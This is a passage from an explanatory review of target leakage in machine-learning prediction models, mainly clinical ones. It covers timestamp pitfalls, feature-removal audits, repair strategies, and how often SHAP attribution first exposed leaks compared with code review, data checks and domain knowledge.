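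The delay between charting and storage is sometimes too short to matter. In MIMIC's example, a heart rate charted at 04:00 is stored at 04:40, which could affect an hourly model but would hardly affect a daily one.

Storage time can also cause problems, because in many systems it is the time of the last change and earlier versions are gone. Filtering by it is safe for the values it keeps, because nobody has changed them since the prediction time, but it blanks every value that someone revised later. If staff revise the records of deteriorating patients more often, the blanks themselves leak the outcome. An auditor can check for this by comparing how often the column is blank in patients with and without the outcome.

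Some values have no timestamp. The cautious approach is to date them to the end of the period they belong to. A diagnosis code, for example, is dated to the end of the admission, so the model can't use it for any prediction made during the stay.

Filtering diagnosis codes by the "present on admission" flag can leave leakage in a model, because the flag describes when a condition began, not when the hospital recorded it. The official American coding rules, CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), instruct coders to mark a condition as present if the patient clearly had it on arrival, even if doctors diagnosed it later. In one example, a patient is admitted with pneumonia and the doctor identifies the bacterium *Pseudomonas* a few days afterward. The code that names the bacterium is marked "yes," so a model that uses the flag to select first-day inputs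 would include information the doctors did not yet have.

The flag can also exclude information that doctors had at admission. For example, if a patient arrives with chronic lung disease that flares up during the stay, a single code covers both the disease and the flare-up. The rules require a "no" for that code, even though doctors already knew about the disease.

### Checking the code and asking the staff

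A program can enforce the time rule once the timestamps are accurate. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) describes one for models that predict students' results from online course logs. It deletes every record later than the cutoff from each source table before joining the tables or computing averages. For each row and group of features, it also saves the latest timestamp among the records it used, and the run stops if that time is after the cutoff. This catches an average that includes a late value, even though the late value can't be seen in the finished column. It wouldn't catch the nurse's entry, because the false time of 08:00 would pass the check.

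As another test, *Challenges and recommendations* suggests processing an admission twice, first using the whole record and then adding data step by step up to each prediction time. If the two runs produce different features for the same moment, future information has entered the first run.

Neither test shows what a timestamp means, so someone has to ask the staff. Ramadan and colleagues recommend involving clinicians, information technologists and informaticians (specialists in clinical data). Useful questions include who fills in the field, what prompts them to, whether anyone overwrites it later, and what a blank means. The answers should cover specific values and dates, unlike the general assurance in the bank's insurance project.

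Ramadan and colleagues also want papers to state briefly where each type of variable came from and when it was available. With that information, readers of the heart failure study described earlier would have seen that "bicarbonate" was an average over the whole stay.

### Removing the feature and its relatives

Repairing a leak often takes more than removing one column. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) predicts deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data. In a second audit, the researchers found that an earlier version of the model had total length of stay among its inputs, next to age and sex. They removed it and also stopped training the model to predict length of stay as a side task. They left out diagnosis codes because the codes had no timestamps to show that they existed at 48 hours. The new results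 replace those in the earlier preprint.

To find columns related to a leaked one, the auditor can look for those that correlate with it, come from the same form, or appear in a formula with it. After retraining, the auditor should inspect the attributions again, since the new model may rely on a column that the old one did not use.

### The heart-attack screening audit

Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed suspect features in stages and measured the effect. They used the same survey as in their test of SHAP, the 2022 Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), in which 25,108 of 442,067 respondents (5.68%) said a health professional had told them they had had a heart attack. Studies of this data regularly report AUROCs near 0.89.

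The researchers sorted 39 features into tiers by how likely they were to leak the outcome. They then trained ten types of model on each tier, from logistic regression to TabICL, a model already trained on other tables. The glass-box model was an explainable boosting machine.

| Inputs | Number of features | Logistic regression | Glass-box model | TabICL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 39 | 0.8911 | 0.8927 | 0.8933 |
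| Without angina or coronary disease and chest scan | 37 | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8440 |
| Also without stroke | 36 | 0.8326 | 0.8354 | 0.8359 |
| Only simple self-reported answers | 15 | 0.8192 | 0.8225 | 0.8222 |

Removing two features, a prior diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, lowered every model's AUROC by 0.049 to 0.051. The loss looks larger in the area under the precision–recall curve, which concentrates on the positive cases. The glass-box model's score on this measure fell from 0.421 to 0.263, where guessing would score about 0.057. Removing prior stroke as well lowered each model's AUROC by another 0.0075 to 0.0086.

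The researchers fixed the tiers before they fitted any model, so they first identified the suspect features through domain reasoning. The experiment then measured how much those features contributed. The researchers used SHAP only as a method under test, and they did not use the glass-box curves to choose which features to remove.

All ten models lost about the same amount, so the extra accuracy evidently came from the features and not from any particular algorithm. The ten scores were within 0.0028 of each other before the first removal and within 0.0045 after it. The removal therefore lowered all the scores without bringing them closer together, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe the models as collapsing into the 0.0045 band.

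There is a strong medical case for calling the coronary diagnosis a leak, although the survey answers don't show whether it came before the heart attack. In Texas DSHS's *2022 Texas BRFSS Questionnaire* (2022), the state health department's version of the survey, interviewers ask whether a professional has "ever told" the respondent that they had a heart attack, angina or coronary heart disease, or a stroke. Most heart attacks result from coronary disease, so a doctor who treats one will usually tell the patient about the disease too. Some people have angina for years before a heart attack, and for them the diagnosis would have been a legitimate predictor. But a screening tool is of little use to someone whose doctor has already diagnosed coronary disease.

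The chest scan is a less certain case. The survey asks about it in a section on lung cancer screening, but in the North Carolina State Center for Health Statistics' *2022 BRFSS Survey Results*, 22.7% of respondents who answered a follow-up question said that a scan had been mainly for screening. The survey doesn't specify the other reasons. Separate figures from the center show that 66.4% of people with two or more chronic diseases had had a scan, compared with 28.4% of everyone else. The column may therefore reflect general ill health as well as care after a heart attack. Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the scan and the coronary diagnosis together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

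### What the scores can and cannot confirm

A fall in AUROC after removing a feature shows that the model had used information it couldn't get from the remaining features, but not that the information was illegitimate. In the last row of the heart-attack table, going from 36 features to 15 lowered the glass-box model's AUROC by another 0.0129, but the removed features included diabetes and kidney disease, which doctors routinely consider when judging a patient's heart risk. Stroke is harder to classify. It shares many causes with heart attacks, and people generally know whether they have had a stroke, so a screening tool could reasonably ask about it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues kept it in their main version.

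Even a very large drop in performance after removing features may not show whether a model has target leakage. In *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring Using Thermoelectric Energy Harvesting*, Malet, Kong and Aragonés (2026) classified the condition of steam traps, which are valves that drain water from steam pipes. Engineers had derived the labels from sensor readings, and the model's inputs came from the same sensors. When the researchers cut the inputs from 108 to 81, macro-F1 fell from 0.8822 to 0.4999. They point out that this doesn't show which of the 27 removed features mattered, or whether the remaining ones are independent of the labeling rules. They could not recover the original numerical rules, so a provenance review can't resolve these questions either.

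An unchanged AUROC is also inconclusive, because the column may be harmless or another column may contain the same leak.

Testing on later data has a similar limit. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models, unchanged, to 430,755 respondents from 2023, and each model's AUROC fell by only 0.0009 to 0.0016. They used 34 features that appeared in both years' core questionnaires, without the coronary diagnosis or the chest scan. The relationships between the answers were therefore stable, but any of the 34 features could still leak, because the 2023 interviewers asked the same questions at the same point in people's lives, after any heart attack had happened. A model with the coronary diagnosis would probably have shown an equally small drop.

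Later data can expose a leak if the test uses the record as it stood when the model ran. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* describes models at a British hospital trust that performed consistently across eight monthly groups of archived test data. In live use, however, information from preassessment and booking forms was only 45–55% complete at prediction time, compared with 85–95% in the archive. Staff had evidently filled in many of the forms later. These late entries could be detected by counting blanks in the live data, but not from the monthly scores.

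### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on what the provenance review found.

| Finding | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| The value never exists by the prediction time | Drop the column and its relatives |
| Earlier values exist and have reliable times | Cut the data off at the prediction time |
| The condition is long-standing but coders record it late | Use codes from earlier admissions |
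| The label is a formula based on the inputs, or reflects what staff did | Redefine the label |
| The value is available in time but its effect reflects treatment | Edit the term in a glass-box model |

Dropping a column is the simplest repair, but other columns often still carry some of the same information. After Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the two most suspect features, their models still included the time since each person's last checkup. They acknowledge that this feature may reflect medical care as well as health, since people who have had a heart attack presumably see doctors more often. Dropping columns can also remove legitimate predictors, as it may have with the chest examinations in the children's respiratory study.

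Truncation, or cutting the data off at the time of prediction, keeps the legitimate part of a column. For example, a model of catheter infections could run every day and use the number of days each catheter has been in so far. On the fifth day, that number would be five for everyone who had kept the catheter since insertion, so the model could no longer use it to tell who would still have one on day 21.

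If the database has only specimen times, developers can leave a gap between the last specimen used and the prediction. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (2026) describes models that estimate blood test results each hour without using any such results from the current or previous hour, because the laboratory may not have reported them yet. The gap has to suit the test, and one or two hours would be far too short for a blood culture.

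Truncation doesn't remove what staff already suspect or plan. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that clinical notes may describe decisions before anyone formally carries them out.

One way to estimate the effect of such notes is to repeat the analysis without the last day or two of each admission. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, recommend this as a standard check but call truncation "a blunt instrument." For patients who die, those days also contain some of the most useful warning signs, so accuracy falls because truncation removes real signal as well as leakage. Truncation also requires knowing when the stay ends, so it can be used to check a model but not to prepare data for live use.

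Using earlier admissions works well for chronic conditions such as diabetes. *Early Prediction of Unplanned 30-Day Hospital Readmission* (2021) describes a model that combines data from the first 24 hours of a stay with detailed records from the previous year, including laboratory results. This adds information without delaying the prediction. But first-time patients have no history, and a blank can mean either that a patient was healthy or that they went to another hospital. Patients admitted near the start of the data set will also seem to have no history, because the data don't include their earlier admissions. Ramadan and colleagues warn that old codes can still change during disputes with insurers.

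A programming error can also include data from the current admission in a patient's history. *Challenges and recommendations* gives the example of a bloodstream infection model in which a history of such infections is the most important feature. It would be surprising for an old infection to have such a strong effect, which suggests that the history column includes the current infection.

When the inputs determine the label, the label has to be redefined. For the autism data, Ben Ammar and Karamti say that no model is ready for clinical use without testing against a proper diagnostic assessment. That testing requires new labels. For kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* points to studies that measure patients at the start and predict who develops the disease later. The same laboratory test can then be a legitimate input, because the label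 depends on a future measurement.

Labels that depend on treatment are a milder problem. If the definition of sepsis requires an antibiotic order, a model can score well by predicting what doctors will order. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026) recommends repeating the analysis with a definition that leaves antibiotics out. Martin-Loeches and Cai prefer outcomes that documentation can't create, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure. Changing the label changes what the model predicts, so the old and new AUROCs are not directly comparable. A new label can also reintroduce the leak, as it did in the Parkinson's study.

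Editing a glass-box term works for treatment confounding, as with asthma in the pneumonia model, but it does little to fix a leaked column. In the SHAP example, the leaked flag's term adds −0.4 to the log-odds of patients without the flag. In live use the flag is empty for everyone, so setting the term to zero raises every patient's log-odds by 0.4. In a model without pair terms, this changes neither the patients' ranking nor the AUROC. The other terms stay too weak until someone retrains the model.

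Removing a feature's terms from a model can leave part of its effect in other columns. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured this when they tried to make their model fairer. At their screening threshold, the model had detected a larger share of past heart attacks in men than in women, by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Setting every term that involved sex to zero reduced the gap to 4.3 points. The rest came through other features, possibly including height and weight, which differ between men and women. Also adding a separate adjustment for each sex reduced the gap to about one point, but that works only because the survey records everyone's sex. A hospital can't adjust for a leaked column this way if the column is still empty when the model runs.

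## Attribution compared with code review, data checks and domain testing

Besides using attribution, researchers look for leaks by rerunning published studies, searching code for known mistakes, examining the raw data, going through the list of variables and questioning each one, and testing models in situations where a suspected leak can't help. Several of these methods are better at finding train–test contamination than at finding outcome proxies, while attribution is better at finding outcome proxies. Published accounts also allow a rough count of how often each method was the first to raise suspicion.

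### Rerunning published work

The most thorough check is to repeat a study from its code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) did this for research on predicting civil wars in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They reviewed 12 papers and found leakage in all four that compared complex models with logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better, although political scientists had believed that such models far outperformed logistic regression.

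Three of the four errors were contamination. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, and two others had wrongly reused a filled-in data set. The fourth paper used proxies for the outcome as inputs. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers. A feature ranking might have exposed the proxies, but probably not the other three errors.

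Researchers can sometimes rerun a study without the original code. Varga (2024), in *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition*, became suspicious of a model that recognized people's movements from disturbances in WiFi signals. The model's original paper reported about 99% accuracy but did not explain how its developers had split the data. Varga rebuilt the model from the published description. Precision was slightly below the published 99.9% when the split ignored identity, so that one person's recordings could fall in both the training and test sets, but much lower when he kept each person's recordings in a single set. The close match in the first test suggests that the original developers had also ignored identity.

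According to Kapoor and Narayanan, most reviews of leakage look only at the papers and not at the code or data, so they undercount errors. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), however, two reviewers independently assessed each of 30 prominent security papers, along with any data and code released with it. They found that 22 (73%) at least partly used information in training that would not be available in practice.

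They could not always tell whether a model relied on irrelevant patterns in its data, because some developers had made no attempt to explain its decisions. Published attributions would have helped with those papers. Even prominent work can go unchecked for years. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* reports that a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage.

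### Searching code for known mistakes

Checking code by static analysis takes much less work, because a program reads the code without running it. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a static analysis tool for notebooks, the documents in which many data scientists write and run their code. The tool traces how data moves from the original file to the commands that train and test a model.

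The tool labels each operation by whether it combines rows. Operations that treat every row separately, such as replacing blanks with a fixed number, can't carry information from one patient to another. Others, such as computing a column's average, combine rows. If the result of combining test rows reaches the training data, the tool reports a leak. It also reports test rows that reappear in training, and cases where a developer has used the same test set repeatedly and has no fresh data left for a final test.

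In one example, a program creates 200 rows with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label, so no model should be more than 50% accurate. The program selects the 25 features most closely related to the label before splitting the rows into training and test sets, and the final model appears 76% accurate. The tool can detect this mistake because the selection step combines all the rows before the split.

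Yang and colleagues checked the tool's results and found it 92.9% accurate, with very few false positives. They then ran it on more than 100,000 public notebooks and found leakage in nearly 30%, including tutorials and competition entries that other people might copy. Some of the affected scores may be only slightly wrong, since they accept that preprocessing training and test data together often has only a marginal effect. This fits Sharma's results for rescaling and filling in medians.

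Yang and colleagues left target leakage out of their tool's scope because finding it requires understanding what the data mean. Suppose a program loads a table of hospital admissions, splits it by patient, trains on one part and tests once on the other. The tool would find nothing wrong, even if one column was a palliative-care code that clinical coders had added after discharge. The column's name might not appear in the program at all, since a program can load a whole table without naming its columns.

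A language model reviewing the same code might flag a column called `is_dead`, but it would need the same documentation as a human reviewer to judge a less obvious column. Code is more informative when the code itself creates the leak, as may have happened with the filled-in values in the children's respiratory study.

### Examining the data before the model

Some leaks are visible in the rows of a data set. Arp and colleagues studied 39,757 pieces of code, 26% of which were labelled as containing a security weakness. While first classifying a random sample by hand, they noticed that certain buffer sizes (the amount of memory the code set aside) seemed to occur in only one class. A count over the full data supported this. A buffer size of 32 appeared 116 times, 115 of them in code without a weakness.

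Arp and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, to examine a neural network trained on this data. The placeholder INT1, which stands for a number in the code, was among the ten most important items for 70.8% of the pieces. Since such placeholders often stood for buffer sizes, the researchers concluded that the network relied on combinations of artifacts.

The attribution evidence is weaker than it first appears. The network's developers had replaced numbers with placeholders, so the network could not distinguish a buffer size of 32 from one of 100. The buffer sizes split most unevenly between the classes were also rare. Brackets and commas ranked among the most important features, and Arp and colleagues admit that the explanations were hard to interpret.

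A simple comparison model gave clearer evidence. It used only sequences of three items, yet its AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.984 for the network. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected 96.3% of the weaknesses and the network detected 81.8%. The network had therefore probably not learned much about how the code worked.

Arp and colleagues used an even simpler baseline on a recording of network traffic from the Kitsune data. The attack began after 74 minutes, and normal traffic appeared to stop then. A rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window reached an AUROC of 0.998, against 0.968 for a specialized neural network. The sudden change may also help explain why a timestamp inflated Vela and Pellicer's results on Kitsune, since in this recording the time alone is almost enough to tell whether an attack is under way.

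A very high score from a very simple model on a supposedly hard task is a reason to check the data. But the score doesn't show what the fault is, and there may be none, because some tasks really are easy. Looking for high scores would also miss a weak proxy for the outcome, which wouldn't raise the score as much.

### Variable lists and checklists

Researchers can also look for leaks by checking how each input could be known before the prediction is made. Faraji, Mendez-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *When high accuracy misleads in literature-derived machine learning*, did this for a model meant to recommend solvents for extracting pesticides from samples. The label marked the solvent that had recovered the most pesticide in each published experiment. They removed 14 variables before training the revised model.

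Six of these were the label itself or measures of how the experiment had turned out, such as the amount recovered. Another seven recorded technical details, such as whether software had managed to read a chemical's structure, and the last was a grouping made afterwards. A SHAP plot might have ranked recovery near the top, but anyone who knew how the label was made could reject it immediately. The technical columns were harder to judge because they might have contained information about how the researchers assembled the data or might have been harmless. Faraji and colleagues removed them as a precaution.

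Checklists are meant to make this kind of review routine. In medicine, TRIPOD+AI sets out what researchers should report about a prediction model, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge its risk of bias. *REFORMS*, a checklist agreed on by 19 researchers from several fields, covers machine-learning-based science more generally. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions about leakage. To guard against outcome proxies, they want researchers to specify which features suit the task and justify the choice with their knowledge of the field.

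Kapoor and Narayanan say that info sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four civil war papers. But they designed the sheets and made this judgment in hindsight, so it doesn't show whether researchers filling them in would have noticed their own mistakes. They acknowledge that researchers can still make false claims in a sheet, and that readers can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis.

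A researcher can also follow good advice on one point and still have a leak. Ramadan and colleagues split their admissions by date in accordance with TRIPOD+AI, but the diagnosis codes still revealed deaths. A review of the variable list depends on the reviewer's answers being correct. In the ovarian cancer study, the researchers checked a column about earlier cancer against the wrong date and kept it, although it may leak.

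Outside reviewers may do better because they have no stake in the result. In the systematic review of catheter infections, reviewers judged 12 of 13 reports to be at high risk of bias from their predictors, mostly because of timing. They did not need attributions to judge this, but they did need to know when a hospital would use each model and when it would have each predictor's value.

### Testing where the leak cannot help

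Someone who suspects a leak can design a test in which the leaked information is missing or the same for every case. If the model's advantage disappears, it probably came from that information. Researchers have tried this with both battery and patient data.

*Selecting the appropriate features in battery lifetime predictions* (Geslin, van Vlijmen and colleagues, 2023) examines a widely used data set of 124 lithium-ion cells. The cells lasted between 148 and 2,237 charging cycles, partly because the experimenters charged them in different ways. If a factory wants to find weak cells among those it treats identically, a model shouldn't be rated highly for detecting how each cell was charged.

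A model given only the charging instructions, with no measurements of how the cells aged, predicted cell lifetime with an average error of 26.4%, compared with 41.2% for always guessing the average. Another model, which used measurements taken during charging, did as well with data from the first cycle as with data from cycle 150. A cell has barely aged after one cycle, so this second model was evidently relying mainly on the charging method.

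Geslin and colleagues then tested models on groups of cells that had all been charged the same way. They compared the charging measurements with measurements taken while the cells discharged, which was done identically for every cell. On ordinary mixed test sets, the charging model had the smaller error, at 13–17% compared with 19–23%. The results for the identically charged groups were mixed:

| Cells in the group | Error with charging measurements | Error with discharging measurements |
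|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 35.9% | 25.0% |
| 7 | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| 8 | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| 8 | 18.2% | 18.0% |
| 9 | 13.4% | 20.0% |

The charging model lost its advantage in only two of the five groups, and in one of those the difference was tiny. Geslin and colleagues argue that two of the other groups were easy because their lifetimes were close to the overall average, and that three unusually durable cells distorted the results for the largest group. They may be right, but that leaves only 14 cells to support the claim. The first-cycle results are more convincing.

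The evaluations of Epic's sepsis model applied the same idea to patients by leaving out predictions made after treatment planning had begun. The early version then did no better than guessing, while the updated version did almost as well as it had with those predictions included. A model can score well by relying on doctors' decisions once they have begun to treat a suspected infection, but before then it has to detect something they have not yet acted on.

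An invented example shows what this test can establish. Suppose there are 100 patients with sepsis and 900 without, and doctors order antibiotics as soon as a patient's temperature passes a certain level. This happens to 60 of the patients with sepsis and 90 of the others. One model uses only the antibiotic order, and another uses only the high temperature:

| Model's only input | AUROC, all predictions | AUROC, before antibiotics |
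|---|---:|---:|
| Antibiotic order | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| High temperature | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Both models give a high score to the same 150 patients, so each has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.75. Patients whom doctors have not yet treated have neither an antibiotic order nor a high temperature, so they all get the same score and both AUROCs fall to 0.5.

The test and SHAP work well together. The test shows that neither model would warn doctors before they act, which is what a hospital most needs to know, but it doesn't show whether a model used a record of treatment or an ordinary vital sign. SHAP would show that immediately, but it wouldn't show that the temperature model is equally useless for early warning.

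A drop in performance at another hospital is harder to interpret. Lasko and colleagues point out that Epic's model did worse in outside use at least partly because the new evaluation defined sepsis more carefully. Performance can also fall because the new hospital treats different patients or uses different codes for the same laboratory test. If the new hospital also fills in the leaked column late, performance may not fall at all.

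A silent trial avoids this last problem. The hospital runs the model on current patients without showing staff the predictions, then compares the predictions with the outcomes. A column that is still empty when the model runs cannot improve its predictions. Live data mattered for the British model of intensive care bed demand because many of the forms it used were still incomplete when it ran.

Silent trials take time, particularly for rare outcomes, and a poor result does not identify the cause. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that trial deployment suits people building a product. A researcher who uses a model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim may have nothing to deploy.

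### What the largest survey of leakage covers

Kapoor and Narayanan also maintain the best-known survey of leakage in science. It collects papers that report errors in their own fields, some of which review dozens of studies and others only one. The totals have changed several times:

| Version | Papers reporting errors | Fields | Affected studies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 preprint | 20 | 17 | 329 |
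| 2023 journal article | 22 | 17 | 294 |
| Website, May 2024 | 41 | 30 | 648 |

The fall between the first two versions probably reflects stricter counting. The preprint counted all 62 studies in a radiology review and all 30 in the review by Arp and colleagues, while the latest table counts 16 and 22 of them, respectively. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the latest total, almost a quarter.

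These numbers don't measure how common leakage is, because the studies aren't a random sample of all research. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the total a likely "vast underestimate", since systematic reviews in many fields find leakage in most of the studies they sample. Most of the fields are medical, and the article suggests this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking published work.

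The survey also provides little evidence about how well attribution works, since most of its entries concern contamination. Only seven of the 41 entries list "illegitimate features", the category that includes outcome proxies. Those seven cover 228 of the 648 affected studies, and not all 228 had this fault. In the civil war entry, for example, one of the four papers had it.

The survey records which errors each paper reported but not how anyone first noticed them. The original accounts give the order of events for four of the seven entries, and each of those errors was noticed in a different way. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues noticed blood-pressure drugs in a published ranking. Arp and colleagues spotted the buffer sizes by hand and used attribution afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan found the civil war proxies by rerunning the analysis, and Geslin and colleagues found their error by reasoning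 about how the battery experiments worked.

### How often attribution made the first catch

The table below adds those four cases to the others in the preceding sections. It counts suspected target leaks in real data, including leaks through the label or the choice of rows. A review of many studies counts once. The table excludes train–test contamination, treatment confounding, leaks that researchers planted as experiments, and possible leaks that nobody has publicly identified. "Attribution" includes any ranking or reading of what a model relies on, not just SHAP.

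| Route to the first suspicion | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Attribution first | Children's chest examinations; blood-pressure drugs; the bank's product count | 3 |
| Another method first, attribution as later illustration | Hospital diagnosis codes; discharge words in surgical notes; buffer sizes | 3 |
| Code or data review, including implausible scores | Mammogram patient IDs; pneumonia records with no codes; civil war proxies; length of stay in an intensive care model; number formats in network data; ovarian biomarkers; autism test scores | 7 |
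| Domain knowledge or documentation | Heart-attack survey; discharge destination in liver cancer; sepsis treatment; catheter time; kidney tests; auction prices; Lending Club loans; Bondora loans; battery charging; solvent recovery | 10 |
| Failure in outside use | Intensive care bed demand | 1 |
| Cannot be determined | Ovarian screening data; Parkinson's rating score; Epic's use of antibiotics; WebSphere; free shipping; jewelry buyers; water quality; network timestamps; small-business loan terms; matrix-multiplication times; soil data; home-equity loans; steam traps; the stock-market and social-network contests | 15 |
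| Total | | 39 |

Attribution was the first method to reveal the leak in 3 of the 24 cases (12.5%) where the route of discovery is known. The share was similar in health (2 of 15) and in other fields (1 of 9). Domain knowledge or documentation came first in 10 of the 24 cases, and code or data review in 7. Attribution came first or second in 6.

Of the three cases in which reading the model caught the leak first, only the one involving children's chest examinations used SHAP. The hypertension and bank cases used other ways of seeing which features a model relied on. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was also found by reading a model, but the table omits it because it reflected treatment confounding rather than target leakage.

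The 15 undetermined cases could change this result substantially. If attribution came first in all of them, its total would be 18 of 39, or 46%. A more realistic adjustment would add only the four cases with some mention of what a model relied on, for a total of 7 of 28, or 25%. Those four are the ovarian screening data, WebSphere, the water-quality data and the matrix-multiplication times.

Some of the other classifications are debatable. Ben Ammar and Karamti demonstrated the autism leak by counting labels on either side of a cutoff, which is a data check, but they may first have learned about the labeling rule from documentation. Reclassifying that case would not change attribution's share. If the model's high response rate first alarmed the bank's team, attribution's share would fall to 2 of 24.

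The order in which people work also favors domain knowledge. In at least four of domain knowledge's ten cases (the auction prices, Lending Club loans, heart-attack survey and solvents), researchers identified the suspect information before they trained the model, so attribution could not have found it first. Without those four, attribution's share would be 3 of 20, or 15%.

A larger problem is that these are published cases, not a random sample. There is usually nothing to publish when a developer sees a strange column at the top of a SHAP plot and deletes it, or when a colleague reads the column names and objects. Nobody knows which happens more often, so the missing cases could change the shares in either direction.

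Papers can also credit SHAP with a discovery after the fact. The ovarian cancer paper gives two conflicting accounts of how its leaking columns were found, and the water-quality researchers credited SHAP with a discovery that did not depend on it. An attribution plot is easy to include in a paper, but a conversation with a nurse or a database manager may go unreported.

The tally doesn't measure how often attribution succeeds when someone tries it, because it doesn't count the leaks attribution missed. A method may rarely be the first to find a leak because it works badly or because researchers use it late. Upendra and colleagues counted misses in their planted-leak experiments, but not misses by people reading SHAP plots of clinical models.

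### Two ways to read the record

These cases can be read as evidence that attribution is a quick first screen. Few people would check the origin of each of the thousands of features in the hypertension data, but the ranking placed the blood-pressure drugs high enough for outsiders to spot them. The children's respiratory study also gives this view some support, because the researchers had already masked diagnostic words and still learned something from the SHAP values. In the bank's case, the model's reliance on one feature raised a justified suspicion.

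The other reading is that attribution mostly shows what a careful reader of the variable list already knew. The critics recognized the blood-pressure drugs because they knew what the drugs were for, and the same names were in the list of inputs. Ramadan and colleagues already knew about the problem with diagnosis codes, so their importance rankings only illustrated it. The ranking did not help when people lacked this knowledge or didn't apply it. For example, the Parkinson's researchers mistook evidence of a leak in their own SHAP ranking for a medical finding.

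The second view assumes that careful readers are common, but researchers' use of the hospital data gives reason to doubt this. According to Ramadan and colleagues, the documentation for both versions of the database includes explicit warnings against using an admission's diagnosis codes to predict events during the same admission, but many researchers did so anyway.

But this also counts against attribution, since those researchers could easily have ranked their features. The two of their SHAP plots examined earlier would not have prompted anyone to check the dates.

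Which reading is closer to the truth probably depends on the number of columns. With 15 survey questions, a person can check in an afternoon when each answer became known, and a SHAP ranking adds little. With thousands of columns, a complete review may never happen, and a ranking at least suggests where to begin. Reviewers still need to check some low-ranked columns, because rare flags and near-copies can rank low.

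An experiment could test whether attribution helps careful readers find more leaks or only find the same ones sooner. Researchers could plant realistic outcome proxies in clinical data sets and give each set to several auditors who know how hospitals work. Some auditors would receive only the variable list and documentation, some only the SHAP plots, and some both. The researchers would then compare the leaks found, the false alarms and the hours spent across the three groups.
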